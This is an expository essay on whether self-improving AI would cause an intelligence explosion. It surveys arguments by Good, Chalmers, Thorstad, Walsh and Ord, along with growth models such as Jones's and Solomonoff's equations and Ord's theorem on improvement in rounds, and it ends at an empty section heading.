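A defender of the singularity can answer that forecasts don't need a definition of intelligence. According to Hutter, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that many cognitive capacities go together with intelligence, whatever exactly it is, and that if those capacities can explode, intelligence may explode too. A defender can also drop the inference from those capacities to intelligence. The capacity that matters for an intelligence explosion is the ability to do AI research, since that lets one generation of machines produce the next.

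Economists who model the process have done something similar. In work Ord describes, Tom Davidson and colleagues assume that AI can already do research as well as a person, then track only how efficiently it uses computing power. Efficiency is much easier to measure than intelligence. A program that gives the same results with half the computation is twice as efficient, and a doubling means the same thing anywhere on the scale, whereas distances on a scale of intelligence are hard to compare.

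The ability to do AI research still needs a test. Leading AI companies could automate nearly all their programming while people still chose the experiments, and observers would disagree about whether machines were doing the research. A usable test might be whether a laboratory's AI systems, working for a year without human researchers, can improve efficiency as much as the staff did the year before with the same computing power. This would be expensive to arrange, but people with opposite views of intelligence could agree on the result.

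Ord points out that a model of efficiency describes an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly an explosion in the amount of labour available, and leaves out intelligence itself. It shows how a company might come to have a billion artificial researchers as good as today's best, but not whether they would have ideas that no human could have. Ord regards such a model as something of a lower bound, since the machines could also work on making their successors more intelligent, but he notes that it does not model an intelligence explosion.

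Under this reply, we also can no longer infer from machines' success at AI research that they will succeed at everything else. Much recent progress has come from training systems on problems whose answers a computer can check automatically. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current systems excel at tasks that have no clean method of scoring. If he is right, machines might become superb at writing faster algorithms while remaining mediocre at diplomacy or raising children. A forecast about AI research could then come true in full without machines surpassing people in general, as Vinge and Good predicted they would.

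Kurzweil's billionfold claim about 2045 is harder to rescue this way because it compares amounts of intelligence directly. If he restated it in calculations per second, people could check it, but it would no longer be a forecast about intelligence.

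## Would machines that design better machines cause an intelligence explosion?

Machines that design better machines would cause an intelligence explosion if each improvement made the next one larger or brought it sooner. Progress would slow down if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the machines' ability to find them. Good's 1965 argument doesn't establish which would happen, and most of the later debate is about that question.

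### Good's argument, step by step

Good needed only a few sentences to make his case, which has five steps.

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
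5. The new machine can design a better one still, and so on, until human intelligence is left far behind.

Good left the fourth step implicit. Chalmers (2010) stated it in *The Singularity*: the machine can design a better machine than any that people can design, and people designed the machine itself.

Good also called it "more probable than not" that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century, according to a quotation in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. They didn't, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on the date.

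Good compares the machine with individual people, but large teams design AI systems. A machine slightly better than the best engineer could still be worse at designing AI than a company with a thousand engineers. Good partly avoids this problem by requiring the machine to be far better than any person. The machine's owner could also run many copies of it.

The bigger problem is Good's conclusion that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. A series of machines can keep improving without ever getting very far. If their abilities on some scale are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 2. Good doesn't say how large the improvements would be or how long each would take.

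### Chalmers's version

Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, developed the argument further. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises.

- There will be AI before long.
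- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The time limits are generous, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban.

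Chalmers argues that there will be human-level AI because the brain is a machine, which engineers should eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

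The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers points out that some methods can't easily be extended. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but getting better at conceiving them doesn't make the children more intelligent. Emulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent either. Machine learning is more promising because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

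The step to AI++ relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which he describes as the most crucial assumption in the argument. The thesis is that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion. In the table, the original designers have an intelligence of 1 and the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent.

| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Gain shrinks slowly (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% …) | Gain halves (10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% …) |
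|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.56 | 1.21 |

With a constant gain, machines become 100 times as intelligent as the original designers by generation 49. If the gain halves each time, which is Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail, they never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than those designers. With the slowly shrinking gain, intelligence has no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase would take more than 10¹⁹ generations. Every column fits Good's description of machines that design better machines.

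Chalmers notes that the proportionality thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence, which in this example is a few dozen. He also accepts that the argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so he limits it to scales that match people's intuitive judgements.

Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that needs no definition of intelligence. It requires an ability that amplifies itself, perhaps programming. It also requires that a second ability, one people care about, perhaps scientific reasoning, rises when the first rises far enough. This version fails if the two abilities are not linked.

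Chalmers thinks that if an intelligence explosion doesn't happen, the most likely reason is a lack of motivation. People or machines might decide not to build more intelligent successors. Such a decision wouldn't refute his prediction, which assumes that nothing of the kind intervenes.

### Do good ideas get harder to find?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He denies that their intelligence will then accelerate for as long as the argument requires, until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He considers the prediction of such growth an extraordinary claim, which should require extraordinary evidence.

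Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. The best-known evidence comes from the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues, who found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity in the semiconductor industry falls by about 6.8 per cent a year, which halves it roughly every ten years.

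Thorstad gives examples from other fields. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not stop discoveries from getting harder to make, because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the people working on them. He is right that the easy discoveries run out whoever does the research. But the pace of discovery also depends on how many researchers there are, and in an intelligence explosion each discovery would make it possible to add more.

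Progress could accelerate even if ideas kept getting harder to find, as the chip figures illustrate. Thorstad dates the eighteenfold fall in productivity to between 1971 and 2014, when density doubled about 21 or 22 times, so each doubling took on average about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If artificial researchers did this work, and each doubling of density let a company run twice as many of them, the supply of research would double each time while the amount needed rose by only 14 per cent. Each doubling would then take about 57 per cent as long as the last.

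This calculation assumes that twice as many artificial researchers do twice as much research. *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025), a reply to Thorstad and other critics, makes a similar assumption. In an online discussion of a draft, one reader objected that copies of the same AI system all have the same ideas and blind spots. Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented engineer whom a laboratory could duplicate. Her copies could work on different tasks and retrain in different specialities, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader replied that a few copies of Ava would be useful, but that a company made up only of Avas would be a "groupthink factory".

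Both have a point. In the chip example, if doubling the number of copies raised research output by only 41 per cent, output would still grow faster than the 14 per cent rise in difficulty. Adding copies would have to be extremely inefficient to stop the acceleration. However, the difficulty of improving AI software may rise faster than it did for chips, and chip research also needs factories. Falling research productivity can therefore slow an explosion or end it earlier, but it doesn't rule one out.

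### Turing and Moore's law as evidence

Thorstad also argues that leading defenders of the singularity have offered little evidence for the growth they predict. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says Turing's relatively small advantage in design ability was the difference between producing a computer and producing nothing of importance.

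Thorstad objects that this example comes from the earliest days of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that large gains will continue over many generations. Thorstad also argues that it confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they didn't design computers. Finally, Thorstad notes that Turing's machines may have had no ability to design anything, in which case they aren't evidence about machines that improve their successors.

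These criticisms are convincing. Chalmers could answer that he claimed only an initial case for the proportionality thesis, and that it needs to hold for only a limited number of generations. That makes his claim more modest but doesn't provide the missing evidence. The thesis might still be true, and measurements of AI research would test it better than Turing's career does.

Thorstad's other main target is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom reasons that the speed at which a system improves equals the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for a fixed amount of improvement. An explosion would follow if effort were high while recalcitrance stayed low. Bostrom suggests several reasons to expect low recalcitrance: engineers might simplify an emulated brain, train a system on a whole library or run it on better hardware.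 Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason they should continue all the way to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight might be enough, but Thorstad replies that this restates the hope for an explosion without giving evidence for it.

Bostrom's historical argument starts from Moore's law. He supposes that AI systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months while design effort stayed roughly constant. If so, recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system further, falls as capacity rises, and machines that contributed to their own design would improve explosively. Thorstad objects that computing power isn't intelligence and that the effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold.

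The rise in effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad thinks. Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed per unit of improvement, but the eighteenfold rise is in the effort needed to double chip density. Density doubled 21 or 22 times between 1971 and 2014, so the last doubling added between one and two million times as much density as the first. The effort per unit of added density therefore fell by a factor of at least 50,000. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a similar point about the work of Bloom and colleagues, arguing that it is unsurprising to need 25 times as many researchers to double the density of chips that are already 32 million times as dense.

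Bostrom's argument therefore still stands as a claim about hardware. Thorstad's other objection is harder to answer, because nobody knows how much intelligence an additional transistor adds.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Even if good ideas were plentiful, one slow part of the process could hold up everything else. Drawing on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, Thorstad considers an algorithm in which engineers can speed up nine-tenths of the work but not the remaining tenth. If they make the nine-tenths a hundred times as fast, the whole algorithm runs about 9.2 times as fast, and no further improvement to that part can make it more than ten times as fast.

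Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion. His example supports only the weaker claim that a bottleneck would limit its speed. If AI research went ten times as fast, ten years of progress would still arrive in one. Engineers would also have a strong incentive to speed up the tenth of the work that remained slow.

AI research has at least two likely bottlenecks. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing ideas often requires a great deal of computing power. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, accept both but think researchers could work around them. They note in their summary that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, so these steps might become faster. Whether they would speed up enough is uncertain, because a better designer cannot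 shorten an experiment that needs a fixed number of days.

Hardware raises further problems. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and that densely packed circuits overheat. Like Berry, he points to the rising cost of chip factories. He doubts that anyone could make mining, construction and power generation thousands of times more efficient overnight.

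The best reply is that an explosion might not need new hardware. Eth and Davidson argue that AI systems could improve their own algorithms quickly enough to set off a runaway process on existing chips. Hutter, by contrast, considers an intelligence explosion implausible with a fixed amount of computing power, even if algorithms improve. The disagreement depends on how inefficient today's algorithms are. If a system could do the same work with a thousandth of the computation, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many artificial researchers on the chips it already owns.

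Physical limits must eventually end the growth of machine intelligence, and Chalmers agrees that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of resources. But machines could be far above the human level by then. Hutter argues that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that reaching those limits would transform the world, even though nothing would become infinite.

### Faster minds and better minds

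Some advocates expect machines to think faster before they think better. Chalmers traces the idea of a "speed explosion" to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1985, and quotes a short version by Yudkowsky. It assumes that engineers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that machines with human ability take over the work. After the first doubling, the machines think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and later ones take six months, three months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, their speed would become infinite after four years.

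The calculation assumes that engineering consists entirely of thinking. Suppose instead that six months of every two-year cycle are spent building and testing chips, and that this time can't be shortened. The doublings then take 24 months, 15 months, 10.5 months and so on, but never less than six months. Speed would eventually double about four times as often as before, but it would grow exponentially and never reach infinity.

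Hutter questions whether a speed explosion would be an intelligence explosion. In a simulated world where everything speeds up together, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. Outsiders see the inhabitants speed up until their activity looks like noise. An intelligence explosion might then happen without anyone observing it.

If only the minds speed up, they have more time to think about each observation, which should improve their decisions, but they receive less new information per hour of thought. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can work out from limited information. A chemist who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for the experiment to finish. Hutter adds that if the computing power goes to additional minds instead, the society may invent things faster without its members becoming more intelligent.

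The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes a related argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He adapts Vinge's remark about running a dog's mind at high speed and says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which a faster processor may not be able to replace.

Advocates can reply that they propose to speed up a competent researcher, not a dog. If a machine can already do AI research as well as a person, running it a hundred times faster gives its owner a century of thought every year. Chalmers similarly says that a modest rise in intelligence, combined with a large rise in speed, would produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. Walsh's argument is therefore a good objection to the idea that speed alone creates intelligence, but a weaker one once machines reach the human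 level.

Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about a 33-million-fold increase. Thorstad finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times as intelligent, and challenges advocates to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially.

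Ord's example of Elo ratings shows that the odds of winning at chess are one such measure. Thorstad's evidence counts mainly against people who treat computing power and intelligence as the same thing. It is weaker against the prediction of an explosion in the amount of research, because twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of a system without making any of them more intelligent.

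### Is the human level a threshold?

Walsh also asks why machines should start to improve rapidly just when they pass human intelligence. Intelligence varies widely among people, so it isn't clear whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the cleverest one who ever lived. He says that Copernicus and Darwin taught people they were less special than they thought, and that AI will probably do the same.

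Some advocates answer that humans are special because no other animal can design intelligent machines. Walsh considers this circular because nobody has shown that people are intelligent enough to design a machine that could set off a singularity.

However, Walsh himself predicted in 2016 that machines would surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years. If he is right, people are intelligent enough to build AI+, and only the step to AI++ remains in dispute. Advocates also need a threshold only for AI research, not for intelligence in general. Once machines can do most of the work of AI researchers, the supply of researchers grows with the number of computers instead of the number of people. Chalmers notes that a machine well below the human level in other respects could start the process if it were good enough at designing successors.

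Another objection, which Walsh regards as one of the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it. When deep learning made computers better at recognising speech and images, people, rather than the algorithms themselves, made the improvements, and they found it difficult. People also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better at learning, and scores on intelligence tests have risen only slowly over the past century.

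The comparison with people is imperfect because engineers can edit software and try out a thousand modified copies of it, which nobody can do with a brain. AI systems now also contribute to AI research, so people no longer do all the improving. But Walsh's distinction still matters, because a system that proves difficult theorems might be poor at deciding which AI experiments to run. Success in mathematics therefore can't replace evidence about AI research.

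### How high could machine intelligence go?

Several of Walsh's arguments concern how far an intelligence explosion could go. He observes that AI systems have often improved quickly at first and then run into difficulties. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, he says, a system will never more than double its intelligence. This is correct if the first improvement is no larger than 50 per cent. A larger first improvement would raise the limit but not remove it. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) replies to Walsh point by point but largely agrees with him on this subject. Yampolskiy expects improvements to become rarer and smaller once researchers have found the easy ones.

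Walsh suggests that the subject matter might also become harder. He cites Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who used the term "complexity brake" for the idea that the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress. Thorstad acknowledges that machines have an advantage here because they can hold much more knowledge than any person.

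Computational complexity is another limit. For some problems, the number of steps required doubles whenever the problem grows by one item, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Other problems are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case, however fast it runs.

These limits apply to people as well, and a machine doesn't have to solve the hardest cases exactly to be far better than a person. No computer can search every possible game of chess, yet chess programs easily beat the world champion. Walsh acknowledges that AI often succeeds with approximate methods, but adds that some problems can't even be approximated well. Complexity would prevent an explosion only if designing better AI were such a problem.

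Hutter asks whether intelligence has an upper limit in principle. It clearly would in a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, because anyone can learn to play perfectly, and after that a faster player is no better. The real world is much richer, but intelligence as Hutter defines it still has a maximum. An explosion might therefore end with minds that differ only in their speed and in the information they have. If people were already near the maximum, they could record such minds, play the recording in slow motion and understand it.

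Hutter doubts that people are near the upper limit of intelligence, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached it. Walsh replies that there is also little reason to think the limit is far above us. Nobody can measure the distance, so how far an intelligence explosion would go is even harder to forecast than how fast it would happen.

### Strong and weak explosions

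Thorstad's critics argue that an explosion could matter greatly even if it were smaller than the one he attacks. In a discussion of *Summary*, an online post about his paper, one reader asked why the growth had to be "sustained", since a few days of it might be enough for machines to overtake people. The reply was that brief accelerations are common and don't always amount to a break in history. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A model published in 1960 implied that the population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed, and the United Nations has projected a peak of around 11 billion.

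The reader's objection is still reasonable, because the importance of AI's growth depends on where it stops compared with human ability. If growth stopped when machines were ten times as productive as the best human researchers, Thorstad would be right that there had been no explosion of many orders of magnitude, but people would no longer be leading research.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson therefore distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. They consider the weak version nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend, though they also think evidence from machine learning makes the strong one plausible. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* is more cautious. It calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but says it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

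Walsh could accept much of this, because he expects superhuman machines and denies only that their intelligence will undergo runaway growth. A forecaster who predicts "an intelligence explosion" should therefore say how much faster progress will become, how long the acceleration will last and how far beyond people it will take machines, all of which Good's argument leaves open.

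## What growth would count as an explosion, mathematically?

In most models, AI progress becomes explosive when doubling the ability of AI systems more than doubles the speed at which that ability rises. The models are variations on one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is the ability of AI systems on some chosen scale, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent p measures how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p, so the speed doubles if p is 1, less than doubles if p is below 1, and more than doubles if p is above 1.

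### Three values of the exponent

Suppose ability starts at 1 and k is 0.7 per year.

| Year | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 16.4 | 60.6 |
| 6 | 21.1 | 66.7 | 9,537 |
| 7 | 30.4 | 134 | 312,500,000 |

With p = 1, growth is exponential and ability doubles about once a year. With p = 0.8, the first doubling takes 1.06 years and each later one takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before. Ability never stops rising, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

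With p = 1.2, the first doubling takes 0.92 years and each later one takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into about 7.1 years, so ability reaches infinity (a mathematical singularity) seven weeks after the last row of the table.

For any p above 1, ability that starts at 1 becomes infinite after 1/((p − 1)k) years. A small change in p moves this date a lot, from about seven years away at p = 1.2 to 143 years away at p = 1.01. In year 2 the columns for p = 1 and p = 1.2 are still so close that a forecaster whose measurements could be off by 15 per cent in either direction could not tell which value of p was right.

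The 1960 model of world population that Thorstad cites is a curve of this kind, with p = 2. The curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, according to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Population growth had accelerated for centuries, but the exponent didn't stay at 2.

### What the exponent is made of

Many recent models derive p from a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's theory, progress depends on the number of researchers and on the ideas they already have:

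dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) measures how productive they are.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. Progress usually increases by less than that, because researchers repeat one another's work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its output.

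The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives a percentage growth rate of δL^λ/A^β. If β is 0.8, each doubling of A makes the next 1 per cent improvement about 74 per cent harder. When β is below 1, adding a fixed amount to A still gets easier as A grows, which is why Bostrom and Thorstad could draw opposite conclusions from the history of computer chips.

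With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises. Jones attributed long-run exponential growth to a rising number of researchers. For steady growth, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so technology doubles λ/β times each time the number of researchers doubles. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r. If r is 1.25 and the number of researchers doubles every ten years, technology doubles every eight years.

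Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Ord explains how recent models adapt the equation. They let A stand for the efficiency with which AI uses computing power, and C for the amount of computing power available. The supply of research labour is then L = CA, because a program that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives

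dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the original equation with k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. The growing workforce adds λ to the exponent, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas subtracts β. So p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which is also when r is above 1.

After efficiency doubles, a laboratory needs 2^(1/r) times as much labour to keep the growth rate steady. If r is 1.25, that is 74 per cent more. The doubling supplies 100 per cent more, so growth speeds up.

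| λ | β | r | p | Outcome with k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | growth rate keeps falling |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | exponential growth |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.2 | infinite after 7.1 years |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.1 | infinite after 14.3 years |

The last two rows have the same r, but one date is twice as far away as the other. This is because p = 1 + β(r − 1), so r determines whether progress accelerates, while β affects how sharply.

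The notation can mislead, because Ord writes r for the exponent p. The two numbers are equal when β is 1, so a reader could confuse them without noticing. Li and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as an illustration, which makes both r and p about 1.39. They took these values from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who discuss the evidence for r in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

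Economists call p an elasticity, meaning that if A rises by 1 per cent, dA/dt rises by about p per cent. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate p by multiplying the elasticities along each feedback loop and adding the results. In Jones's model with artificial researchers, existing ideas contribute 1 − β and the workforce contributes λ. Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that these numbers stay constant. If p falls below 1 when some resource runs short, an acceleration that had been sustaining itself will end.

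### Solomonoff's model

Ten years before Jones, Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) modelled machines that do the research that makes computing cheaper. This model is the source of the "speed explosion" that Chalmers describes, in which doublings of computing speed take two years, one year, half a year and so on, so that infinitely many fit within four years.

Solomonoff's own version also includes money. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. R = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. The model has two equations:

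dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

The first says that the community grows faster when spending is higher or computing is cheaper. The second says that computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set a at 0.173, so that the cost would halve every four years if the community stayed the same size. Together the equations give

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and the model behaves like the basic equation with p = 2. The community becomes infinite after about 4.5 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long.

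That conclusion depends on computing getting cheaper without anyone spending more on chip factories. By Berry's figures, each generation of factory costs about twice as much as the last, which suggests that a constant budget would not be enough. Solomonoff recognised that the continued fall in computing costs was the critical assumption. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations no longer hold. He expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in 11 years, which is still enough to fit a century of discoveries into one year.

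Solomonoff suggested in an afterthought that λ might be above 1 for machines. Scientists can share only what they can put into words, whereas the parts of one large machine can share everything in detail, so doubling the machine's size might more than double its output. Li and colleagues borrow a value of 1.40, which implies this, although Ord describes λ in Jones's model as at most 1.

Moravec later found that speeds need not double each time. According to Ord, it is enough for the speed of each generation to rise with the square of its number. If the first generation takes two years, the second takes a quarter of that, the third a ninth, and so on, and infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years. If speed rises only in proportion to the generation number, the times are 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on. These also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit, so only finitely many generations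 fit into any finite period. A thousand generations take 15 years, and a million take 29.

### Improvement comes in rounds

In the equations for dA/dt, every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, a laboratory designs, trains and tests a system before using it to develop its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and argues that it matters more than the size of the improvement.

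If p = 2, k = 1 and ability starts at 1, ability in the continuous equation reaches infinity after exactly one year. If improvement instead comes in yearly rounds, each adding A² to ability, then ability is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and 3,263,442 after five. This is much faster than exponential growth, but ability is finite at every date.

Ord generalises this in a theorem about improvement in rounds. Ability reaches infinity by some finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

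- The generation times add up to a finite total, which means they must shrink towards zero fast enough.
- The improvements add up to more than any finite amount, so ability grows without bound.

To prove this, suppose first that the generation times have no finite total. Then only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite on that date. If the times have a finite total but the total improvement is bounded, ability stays below some fixed level. If the times have a finite total and the total improvement is unbounded, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and ability passes every finite level before then.

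Large improvements in each generation can't produce a mathematical singularity if generation times shrink too slowly. In the first of Ord's two examples, the generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each multiplies ability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth generation, just over two years in, it is a number with 620 digits. There is still no singularity, because the generation times have no finite total.

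In the second example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to ability. After 13 years and a million rounds, ability has risen by about 14. But infinitely many rounds take only about 101 years in total, so there is a mathematical singularity at that date. Anyone living through the two histories would call the first one an explosion, so a mathematical singularity is a poor definition of an intelligence explosion.

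Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for ability that goes to infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" when p is above 1. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for a dramatic AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of progress into months or less. Ord's theorem makes growth to infinity in finite time very unlikely, but it does not count against the speed-up that Chan and colleagues describe. Two forecasters who expect the same future could therefore give very different probabilities for an "intelligence explosion" if they define it differently.

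### Super-exponential growth without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. The time needed to rise by one small step is the size of the step divided by the speed at that level, so for any equation dA/dt = f(A), the time to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from the starting level to infinity.

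A singularity occurs only if ability, A, becomes infinite in a finite time. If A grows at a rate of A log A, it grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. With a natural logarithm and a starting value of 2, ability is 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and about 1.1 million after three. Kurzweil preferred this equation in 2003 because it avoids infinity. Ord thinks it could describe researchers who each become slightly more productive as their number grows, but even a little duplicated effort could change the result.

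In continuous equations, only a narrow range of cases grow faster than exponentially without reaching a singularity. Such growth is normal when improvement comes in rounds. It occurs whenever improvements rise more than proportionally with ability and each round takes at least some minimum time, such as a week or an hour.

Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of Ord's argument. The closest reply is from Li and colleagues, who reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They take Jones's model with artificial researchers and assume that an improvement enlarges the workforce only after a fixed delay, such as the time needed to deploy it. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity. Over a period as long as the delay, the size of the workforce depends only on progress made before that period, so the workforce is finite and makes a finite amount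 of progress.

Growth is still extreme. With r at 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, ability would go from a thousand to a million in about 6.4 months, and to a trillion in the next 6.4 months.

Li and colleagues point out that their proof would not cover a system that also had an instantaneous feedback loop. Some loops are already very fast. An AI system can take seconds to rewrite the software around it that controls how it uses tools and checks its work. Ord answers that these loops affect only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher. An unchanged model that keeps rewriting its surrounding software would probably soon run out of improvements. Better training methods take months to produce results, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. *What Improves, Who Drives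 It* (2026), a review of research on recursive self-improvement, also notes that larger gains in one generation don't necessarily shorten the next.

Generation time also affects forecasts of when growth will reach a given finite level. In the example with p = 2, the continuous equation passes 1,000 just before the end of the first year, while yearly rounds don't pass it until the fourth. The shorter the rounds, the longer the continuous equation remains a good approximation. A forecaster who uses it should therefore say how long a round takes, and Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report this.

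### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases. At first, people do the research and ability grows exponentially at human speed. Then AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so growth is super-exponential. When generation times can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, ability levels off near a ceiling.

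If ability doubled every year at human speed and every month at machine speed, two years at machine speed would multiply it by 2^24, or about 17 million. Most of the growth could happen after the growth rate had stopped rising, so a forecaster who looked only for a rising rate might miss the most important phase.

The machine-speed phase is exponential only if each round multiplies ability by the same factor. Ord finds this assumption plausible but doesn't derive it. Li and colleagues' delayed model also has a minimum delay, but its growth is super-exponential because each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last. A minimum generation time therefore prevents growth from reaching infinity in finite time, but doesn't determine whether that growth is exponential.

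Ord lists several possible limits on an intelligence explosion. The best possible silicon chip might fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network might fall far short of the best possible program. Some skills might also be missing from the training data, or the process might stall early because of a weakness in the AI system that started it. Two intelligence explosions could therefore stop at very different levels. Ord criticises discussions that assume the result would be a perfectly rational mind. In an interview with Wiblin in July 2026, he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion.

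### Could anyone recognise the curve?

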